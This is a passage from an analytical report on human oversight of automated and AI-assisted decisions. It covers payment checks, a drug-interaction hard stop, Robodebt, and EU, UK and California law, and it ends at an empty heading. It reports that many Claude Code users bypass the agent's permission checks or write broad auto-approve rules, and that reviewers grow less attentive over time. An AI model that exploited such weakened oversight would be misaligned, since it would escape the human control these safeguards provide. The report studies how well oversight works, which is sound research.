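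Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out another limit of deciding first. People still have to make sense of the AI's answer afterwards, by which time they are anchored to their own. A clerk who has already chosen an order may defend that choice against a correct warning. One alternative they discuss is a system that gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. It could show the clerk that the account number is new and the amount is normal. They argue from theory and earlier studies and don't test the idea themselves. They accept that high automation may be better when stakes are low or time is short.

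### Delay

A 30-second wait gives people time to form their own view. A longer wait can also protect them from pressure, which matters because fraudsters usually give a reason why the money must leave immediately. Chen and Schmidt describe waiting periods as a way to curb choices that people make in a "hot" state and would regret when calmer. The delay can also give someone else time to find out what is happening.

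The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed British banks to delay suspicious payments since October 2024. A bank normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer, it can hold the payment for up to another 72 hours while it contacts the customer or a third party, such as the police. It normally has to tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and it is liable for any interest or charges the delay causes.

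Those conditions make this friction well designed, at least in theory. The bank must have a specific suspicion, so most payments go through as usual. It must also need the time to make enquiries, and it bears some of the cost if it is wrong. The customer also learns why the money hasn't moved, which may be enough to end a fraudster's influence over them.

The value of a delay depends mostly on how often the bank's suspicions are correct. Suppose a bank holds 100 payments of £4,000, of which 20 are scams, and half of the victims change their minds. The holds prevent £40,000 of losses, so they are worthwhile unless they cost the other 80 customers more than £500 each on average. If only one of the 100 is a scam, the expected saving is £2,000, and the holds are worthwhile only if they cost the other customers less than about £20 each on average. Delaying a payment to a friend might cost nothing,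 but delaying a house purchase could cost far more than £500.

If a payments desk holds every new account overnight, a forger who expects the hold can send the invoice a day earlier.

### Asking for reasons

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the attention, judgment and skill that supervision needs, so developers and employers should build in steps that make people think. One such step is the "reasoning probe", a short question at a high-stakes moment, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Someone who hasn't read a payment can still approve it, but will find that question harder to answer.

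The article is a position paper with no experiment. Mitchell and colleagues take the idea of reasoning probes from earlier research and mark only a few other items on their list as new. They also suggest that people write down their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation, which would reduce anchoring and leave a record for auditors.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report the nearest test in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants judged whether the work was ready, answered a prompt that depended on their group, then judged it again and gave written feedback.

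One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the AI's plan, either from a list or in their own words. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often and the "what if" group accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The paper's abstract calls the assumptions exercise the most effective at reducing over-reliance. It did rank first, but the experiment doesn't establish that it works better than having no exercise.

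Ghosh and colleagues' adjusted results appear to conflict with their raw ones. In the raw results, the assumptions group was the most accurate. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, they report that the odds of an accurate judgment were 55% lower with the assumptions exercise than with no exercise. They describe the two sets of results as consistent, so a label may be reversed. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak support for asking approvers about assumptions.

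Participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, even though it did worse. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one, which is a reason to be cautious about Mitchell and colleagues' advice to combine several mechanisms.

Written reasons may still be worth trying because they are cheap. If a note takes a clerk one minute and costs 50p, and the average unrecallable payment has an expected loss of £40, the note pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by 1.25 percentage points. But such a small gain is hard to measure. If clerks started at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, an experiment would need more than 10,000 planted errors in each group to detect the gain reliably.

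The wording of the question probably matters. A clerk can answer "Why are you approving this?" with "Looks fine" every time, but "Who confirmed the new account number, and where did you find their phone number?" is harder to answer without doing the check.

### A second person

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, if they don't both miss the same ones. If two clerks each stop half of the wrong payments and their misses are independent, together they stop 75%. If both rely on the same misleading summary, the second may add nothing. Even independent reviewers don't achieve much if each catches few errors. Two people who each catch 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%.

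Dishonesty is a stronger reason to involve someone else. A clerk who can both add a bank account and release money to it can steal without help. If different people do the two jobs, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar separation for AI, so that the person who oversees an agent doesn't benefit when its output is approved. For instance, a sales manager on commission is a poor choice to approve the discounts an agent offers.

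In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon disputed how far AI was to blame for the outages.

Requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted code changes makes sense if that engineer knows something that the author and the AI system don't, such as which other services depend on the code. It makes less sense to base the requirement on AI use, because a corrected spelling mistake and a change to the checkout system could both be AI-assisted, but only the checkout change could stop customers from buying anything. As more code comes from AI, the rule would cover almost every change, and senior engineers would face approval fatigue. Some engineers might also stop mentioning that they had used AI. A rule based on what the change could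 break and how quickly someone could reverse it would avoid both problems.

The reported rule is also not evidence that such approvals work. Testing that would require comparing outage rates with and without them, and accounting for any other safeguards Amazon introduced at the same time.

### A block that changed behaviour and delayed treatment

Most of these steps leave people free to carry on. Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger step in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to ordering software that almost completely blocked the combination or to a control group without the block.

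An alert counted as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the triggering drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the blocked group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, a larger effect than most attempts to make people reconsider a decision have.

The trial nevertheless stopped early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two warfarin. The software's design relied on the assumption that withholding the drug was the safe choice, which was wrong for these patients.

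The two sets of figures are hard to weigh against each other. If the blocked group had behaved like the control group, clinicians would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111, so the block changed roughly 85 decisions, with about one known harmful delay for every 21 changed. If one in 20 of those decisions had prevented a serious bleed, the block would have prevented about four bleeds and caused four harmful delays. If one in five had, it would have prevented about 17 bleeds for the same four delays. The trial's main result can't show which estimate is closer because it measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. It also counted a dropped order as a success even if the patient needed the drug.

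The strong block was dangerous when cases were urgent. A hospital could keep the block and give clinicians a fast way to override it, such as calling a pharmacist who answers at once. The payments desk would need something similar for urgent payments to new accounts.

### When friction is worth its cost

Friction is justified when the harm it prevents exceeds everything it costs, including time, delay, workarounds and legitimate cases that people abandon. The earlier formula for a reviewer who sometimes stops good decisions needs only one more term:

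d(1 − p)L > c + pfF + k

Here d counts only the errors that the step prevents and any existing check would miss, and k is the average cost of workarounds. The term f now covers both good cases that people abandon and those that a reviewer wrongly stops, and F is the cost of losing one good case.

A phone call to the supplier is easily worth making when a payment cannot be recalled. If an average payment of this kind has a 1% chance of error, a call that stops 90% of errors prevents £36 of expected loss. The call costs £10, plus about £2 if it delays 2% of good payments at £100 each. Ignoring workarounds, the call is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about one in 300. For a recallable payment, where an error would lose £40, the chance of error would have to be nearly one in three.

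Workarounds matter most when they aren't random. If clerks skipped a fifth of the calls at random, the costs and benefits would both fall by a fifth. But people skip steps when they are in a hurry, and forgers try to make them hurry. If the skipped fifth contained half of the forgeries, the benefit would fall from £36 to £18, and the cost only from £12 to about £9.60. The desk should therefore measure d across all payments, including those that clerks process without a call.

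Abandoned cases are the easiest harm of friction to overlook, because they can look like savings. For example, a shop might receive 1,000 refund claims of £20 each, 50 of them false. If it starts asking for photographs and a written explanation, and this puts off 80% of the false claimants and 15% of the honest ones, it avoids £800 in false refunds but also keeps £2,850 that it owes to honest customers. Its accounts would show a saving of £3,650, more than three-quarters of which it should have paid out.

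In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises administrative burden and calls friction that keeps people from benefits, licences and services "sludge". He reports that the United States government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on the public in 2015. This burden can stop people from getting help they are entitled to, especially because many put off tedious tasks or wrongly assume they will get round to them later. Sunstein wants public and private institutions to carry out regular "sludge audits" and remove any friction they can't justify.

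Sunstein accepts that friction can protect a programme from false claims or give people time to reconsider a reckless choice. But he thinks these justifications are usually more attractive in principle than in practice. An organisation can describe almost any form as a safeguard, and it rarely counts the people who give up halfway through.

Friction doesn't have to apply to everyone. The shop could pay most £20 claims at once and ask for photographs only when the same customer has made several claims that month. If it asked for photographs for 100 claims, including 40 of the false ones, and the request had the same effects as before, it would prevent £640 of false refunds and deprive honest customers of £180. That is four-fifths of the benefit of asking everyone, with about 94% less harm to honest customers.

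Selective friction needs a reliable way to choose cases, however. If the shop's signal were no better than chance, the shop would question 100 claims and find only five false ones, and the balance would be as bad as before. The burden could also fall repeatedly on the same honest people, which raises questions of discrimination law as well as cost. Even under a selective rule, a bank could hold the same honest customer's payment every month.

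## Decisions about people: law, fairness and the right to a human

When a company's payments desk skips a check and pays the wrong account, the company saves the cost of the check but bears the loss. In decisions about jobs, credit, benefits and medical care, the organisation still saves money by skipping a check, but someone else suffers most of the harm if the decision is wrong.

Suppose a lender's AI system recommends refusing a loan, and a review by a loan officer would cost £20. If the refusal is wrong, the lender loses £200 in profit and the applicant loses £3,000, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold, τ, is 0.90 if the lender counts only its own costs, and about 0.994 if it also counts the applicant's loss. The lender would issue a refusal that scores 0.95 without review under the first threshold, but would review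 it under the second.

Even the second threshold can't show whether skipping reviews is fair, however accurate the estimates of p and L, because the formula lets one party's savings cancel out another's loss. If the lender skips 10,000 reviews, it saves £200,000. If this causes 50 wrongful refusals, the total loss is £160,000, so skipping the reviews appears to be worth £40,000. But the applicants bear £150,000 of the loss and get none of the savings.

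The lender may also owe the applicant an explanation. Someone who learns only that her score was too low can't tell whether the system confused her with a neighbour of the same name. An explanation is useful even when the refusal is correct, because it shows her what she could change or gives her grounds to argue that the lender's criteria are unjust.

A right of appeal can reverse a wrong refusal only if the person uses it. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants, 20 appeal and 18 win. Then 82 of the 100 still have no loan, but the lender might think its appeals process works well because 90% of appeals succeed. Some people won't appeal because they don't suspect a mistake. Others may be ill or unable to find the documents they need. At work, an employee may be afraid of annoying the manager who hears the appeal.

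### When the automated decision is better

A person shouldn't necessarily make every decision of this kind. Someone who waits six weeks for an officer to approve a benefit goes without the money in the meantime, and officials can be prejudiced or inconsistent. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites research on people who overrode a model's predictions. A small group improved on the model, but most overrides either did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already advantaged.

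If officers wrongly refuse 8% of the applicants who would have repaid, and the system wrongly refuses 5%, insisting on an officer means that 30 more of every 1,000 such applicants are denied loans. Those 30 people have as strong a claim to fair treatment as someone who would like to speak to a human. The stakes can be higher in medicine. In the MASAI trial, screening found more cancers when software helped decide how many radiologists read each scan, so a rule against using the software might have left some women undiagnosed for longer.

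This argument is persuasive where the organisation can show that its system is more accurate, but that is hard to show. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. An employer has the same problem with the applicants it rejects. To estimate how often it wrongly refuses people, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of those its system would have refused, and accept some losses.

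A lender can get much of the benefit of automation by letting the system approve loans by itself but having an officer decide before any refusal goes out. Most good applicants would then get an instant answer, and the rest could explain their situation to the officer. This arrangement is less attractive when a wrong approval also does harm, such as leaving someone with a loan they can't repay.

### Robodebt

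Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation relies on the people affected to find its mistakes. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used software to claim that people had received too much welfare. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, which works out to roughly A$4,000 each.

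The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The software spread a person's income for a tax year evenly over 26 fortnights, then worked out what benefit the person should have received in each one.

In a simplified example, a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year. She then stops work, claims a benefit for the other half, and truthfully reports earning nothing. Her annual income is A$15,600, which averages A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, so the software, using that average, calculates that she was overpaid A$225 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her A$2,925, although she owes nothing.

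Cases like hers were common. An expert who reported to the commission explained in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging assumes people earn steadily throughout the year. Many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and students' work follows the academic year, which doesn't match the tax year.

Before Robodebt, government officers investigated mismatches between tax records and reported income, and could ask an employer for payslips before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients who got a letter had to explain the mismatch themselves, and if they couldn't, the software used the average. The debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips from a casual job they had left five years earlier.

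The software also could not recognise a doubtful case. It treated three months of bar work the same way as a year of steady wages, and it had no signal, such as a low confidence score, that would send the bar worker's case to an officer. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission described the automation as "extremely rigid" because it could take only the actions its rules defined for the data it received.

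In principle, the errors could be corrected. A recipient could supply payslips or appeal to a tribunal, and the government could cancel the debt and refund any money it had collected. But recipients first had to realise that the government's calculation was wrong. That is difficult when an official letter states an exact amount, so many would have paid debts they didn't owe.

Refunds also couldn't undo the harm done in the meantime. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people feel like criminals. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

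Appeals also failed to stop the scheme, even though tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes. Each ruling could cancel one person's debt, but the software went on producing others by the same method. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government persisted for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

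Officials in the social services department warned in early 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The commission found that the proposal later sent to Cabinet was misleading because it did not disclose the intended use of averaging.

An approval click would probably not have prevented the harm. An officer who compared the student's debt with her tax record would have seen that the annual income was correct and the arithmetic was sound. The officer would have needed the student's payslips, or her own account of when she had worked, to discover that she owed nothing.

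### The European rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

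In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) considered how far this rule reaches. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whether to lend.

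The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The judges also worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

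Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on that finding about what banks do with low scores. A score that banks treated as one consideration among several might not count as a decision. The judgment also concerned the company that produced the score, so it doesn't directly settle when a loan officer's involvement is too slight to count. Still, a lender would be wise to check how often its officers lend to people its system recommends refusing. If they almost never do, the lender will struggle to show that the officers make the decision.

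The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. A lender must therefore comply even for the 82 applicants who never appeal.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. According to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, the British version largely prohibited solely automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions about people if they tell them about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

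Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion, are still subject to tighter limits. An organisation can automate them only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest.

A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, meaningful and competent. By that standard, an officer who approves 200 refusals an hour is probably not meaningfully involved in the decisions.

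The intelligence services face a much weaker test of human involvement. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. It would seem to be enough that an official could have stepped in, even if they never looked at the decision.

The British reform makes it easier to give people quick, accurate decisions, but it also shifts much of the protection to after the decision, when the affected person has to ask for it. People who received Robodebt letters were in the same position. A British lender could reduce the risk by offering a human review with every refusal and letting the applicant accept it with one click instead of writing a letter.

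### The EU AI Act, California and Singapore

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

Reviewers who are aware of a bias can still give in to it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. A company could perhaps comply by training its reviewers and giving them a stop button, even if they then missed most errors. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

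These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028 (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The GDPR applies in the meantime.

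California has gone further on dismissals with the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it will limit employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill, *SB 947* (2026). National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains the two main rules. An employer can't rely solely on such a system. If it relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

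Corroborating a decision is harder than approving it, because the reviewer has to find support for it. But the law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Going back to the same data wouldn't have exposed a Robodebt error, so an employer that wants to catch mistakes should require some evidence that the system didn't use, such as a conversation with the employee.

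The employer must also give a dismissed employee written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. On request, it must describe the employee's data that the system used. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers will probably dispute its meaning in court.

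The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $100, an employer weighing only these two amounts would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of paying the penalty was below 20%. But public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, so the risk may be much greater.

The law doesn't cover hiring. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader version that also applied to recruitment, promotion and other decisions. According to HR Dive, he objected that it would have imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most innocuous tools. His concern is reasonable, since people would soon stop reading notices about every scheduling program. But an applicant whom software rejects may be worse off than a dismissed employee, who at least knows the employer and has a work record to cite.

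Newsom signed a separate law for medical care, AB 1979. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, though AI can still advise, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

The table compares when the main rules involve a person.

| Rule | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A person must be involved unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows automation | The affected person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
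| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Usually nobody has to be involved, unless the decision uses sensitive data | The affected person can make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the decision |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | A person must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Article 14 gives the affected person no right of appeal |
| California: SB 947 | A person must corroborate an output on which the employer primarily relies | The employee gets a notice and can ask what data the system used |

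Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), leaves more to each bank's judgment. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes its approach in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. MAS's AI risk guidelines urge financial institutions to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. Its Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework gives more detailed guidance on how banks can authorise and record an AI agent's actions and escalate them for human review.

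Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls, and that the industry needs evidence on where reviewers catch problems and where they only add delay. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. His company sells software to banks, but his argument is sound. His test is also harder to pass than a rule that only requires a person to be present. Matching oversight to risk still leaves open whose risk the bank should measure. A wrongful refusal may expose the bank to a loss of £200 and the customer to a loss of £3,000.

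### How routing by confidence can disadvantage a group

Sargeant and colleagues argue that escalating low-confidence cases can discriminate even though the same threshold applies to everyone, because models' predictions tend to have lower confidence for groups that are under-represented in the training data. In lending, for instance, past discrimination may have left some applicants with short or patchy credit histories.

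Suppose 900 of a lender's 1,000 applicants have long credit histories and 100 have short ones. At the chosen threshold, 10% of the first group and 40% of the second go to an officer for review. People with short histories are a tenth of the applicants but nearly a third of those under review (40 out of 130). If a review takes five days and everyone else gets an instant answer, people with short histories are four times as likely to wait. This disparity can occur even if the scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups.

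The extra attention might help these applicants if officers correct the system's mistakes, but it might also expose them to officers' prejudices that other applicants avoid. European law treats access to a human as a protection, whereas Sargeant and colleagues regard being diverted to one as a possible disadvantage. Both views can be right, because a careful review benefits someone facing an automatic refusal but delays someone who would have been approved instantly and may now lose the loan.

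Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it. If low confidence tracks the characteristic closely enough to serve as a proxy, the rule could be direct discrimination, for which the law allows almost no justification. Sargeant and colleagues expect indirect discrimination to be easier to prove.

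One paper compares two ways to handle an uncertain prediction. In "selective abstention", the system withholds the prediction and the officer decides without it. In "selective friction", the officer sees the prediction with its confidence score. The paper concludes that both can be unlawful but prefers selective friction, because the officer gets more information and a reason to be careful. This conclusion is based on legal analysis and hypothetical cases about credit and content moderation, not on an experiment.

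They may underrate one advantage of withholding a prediction, which is that it can't sway an officer who hasn't seen it. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meal photographs gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Its averages imply the following accuracy for people who saw the advice at once and people who had none.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw its advice | 72% | 8% |
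| People without its advice | 40% | 49% |

On these figures, showing the advice improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 56% of the time. That favours showing a prediction with 80% confidence and withholding one with confidence just above 50%. The threshold would probably be higher for loan officers, who should do better unaided because they choose between two outcomes instead of about ten ingredients. A lender could find its own threshold by randomly hiding the prediction from officers in some uncertain cases. It would also need to check the results separately for each group, because a policy that helps on average could still harm applicants with short histories.

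Sargeant and colleagues warn that treating groups differently by design can itself be direct discrimination, so it is safer to reduce the harm of being escalated than to set a different threshold for each group. The lender could promise an answer within a day, or accept rent payments as evidence from anyone with a short credit history. Better evidence would also make the system more certain about these applicants, so fewer would have to wait.

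### Green's objection and a reply

Ben Green makes a more basic criticism of these laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can do this, but he argues that the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial system seem acceptable. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for having chosen the system by pointing to the human in charge.

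Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should need democratic approval to proceed.

Robodebt supports much of his case. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That human would have needed the authority to stop the scheme, because its design was unlawful and anyone following its rules would still have issued unlawful debts, only more slowly. The commission's own recommendations, which IDM lists, combine a clear route to review with published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine.

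A good reply to Green is that catching errors at the point of approval is only one reason to involve a person. In the experiments where reviewers missed most errors, they assessed a machine's proposal without hearing objections from anyone it affected. Someone who hears an appeal learns facts the system did not have, such as the months in which a student worked. The tribunal members who heard Robodebt appeals recognised that averaging was wrong, but the government failed to act on their rulings.

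Human decisions also have advantages that have little to do with accuracy. An officer can give a benefit claimant reasons and answer questions about them, or make an exception that the rule's drafters hadn't considered. If the decision turns out to be indefensible, the claimant can hold somebody responsible. These are good reasons to want a human decision even where the system makes fewer mistakes, but only if the officer has the time and authority to change the outcome. Green's criticism still applies to an officer who must process 200 cases an hour and can't do any of this.

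Green's proposal is compatible with this reply, since he would keep human oversight where an agency can show that it works. The two views differ mainly when that evidence is missing, because Green would then hold back the algorithm, whereas most current laws let an organisation use it once a person oversees it. For decisions that can lead to someone losing a home or a job, Green's position seems better, at least for the system's refusals. The organisation can still let the system approve applications while it tests whether its reviewers catch wrongful refusals. It should also treat a successful appeal as evidence about every similar case. If a tribunal finds that one debt rests on an invalid calculation, the agency should stop using that calculation and reopen the other debts it produced, including those of people who never complained.

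## Keeping thresholds and friction working

The payments desk can set its thresholds well in January and still have poor controls by December, even if nobody decides to relax them. The vendor may replace the model, or the company may start buying from suppliers abroad, whose invoices look different. Clerks who used to match invoices to orders all day may come to do it only when the system prompts them. Somebody may exempt "trusted" suppliers from the phone call because it annoys them. The threshold would still be 0.999, but the error rate and the catch rate would both have changed.

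### Steps that people remove

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can itself run almost anything. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so either nearly all or about half of the rule-writers had given up most of the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

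A developer who has approved the same test command forty times has a good reason to write a rule that approves it automatically. But the rule lasts until someone deletes it, and it may cover commands the developer never had in mind. A clerk who exempts a supplier from phone checks after twenty uneventful calls takes a similar risk, because a fraudster may later take over that supplier's email account.

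Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, but they stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches modes. A payments desk could make every exemption from the phone call expire after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it and gives a reason. It should also count its exemptions, since a rising total suggests that a step is too burdensome or aimed at the wrong cases.

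Reviewers can also stop paying attention without changing any setting. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for a similar decline over months. It compared early and late reviews by the same 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pieces of AI-written code submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share software. It reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. However, the coding agents may have improved over the same months, which would make some of the extra approvals correct. Ruling that out would require checking the approved code or planting faults in it.

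### Reviewers who lose practice

A clerk who seldom does the work unaided may lose the ability to do it. There is little direct evidence of this, and it comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that flags possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

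Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the second group may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

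| | Before | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but after it was removed, their performance was about the same as at the start, adjusting for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors each did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, too few to show much about any of them.

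These studies leave deskilling as a possibility, and a payments desk can guard against it with little effort. Once a month, each clerk could match 20 invoices, including a few with planted errors, without seeing the system's answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, recommends scheduling this kind of practice and regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided.

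### Auditing automated decisions

The desk's first routine task is to check a random sample of the payments that nobody reviewed. Complaints reveal only the errors that someone noticed, and a sample of low-scoring payments would miss errors the system made with high confidence. If the true error rate is e, an audit of 300 payments finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)³⁰⁰.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 300 payments | Chance of finding at least one |
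|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% |

Finding an error in an audit barely helps distinguish a 1% error rate from a 0.5% rate, because either will usually produce at least one error. An audit that finds no errors is more informative, but still weak evidence. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, it would leave an 18% chance that the true rate is 1%.

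When the desk catches 90% of errors in time, the error loss is £436, and a £4 check by a perfect clerk pays for itself only if more than about 0.92% of payments are wrong. The desk should therefore check these payments if the error rate is 1%, but not if it is 0.5%. It needs about 2,000 cases to tell these rates apart, and would expect 20 errors at the higher rate and ten at the lower. If it took 12 or fewer errors as a sign of the lower rate, it would mistake the higher rate for the lower about 4% of the time and recognise the lower rate about 79% of the time. Where an error costs only £40, the break-even error rate is 10%, and 300 cases are more than enough to show that either rate is below it.

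This assumes that the auditor finds every error. An auditor who caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would have a 34% chance of finding even one in 300 payments, even if 1% of them were wrong. Auditors therefore need better evidence than the original decision was based on, such as the supplier's own statement of what it is owed.

### When a refusal hides its own mistakes

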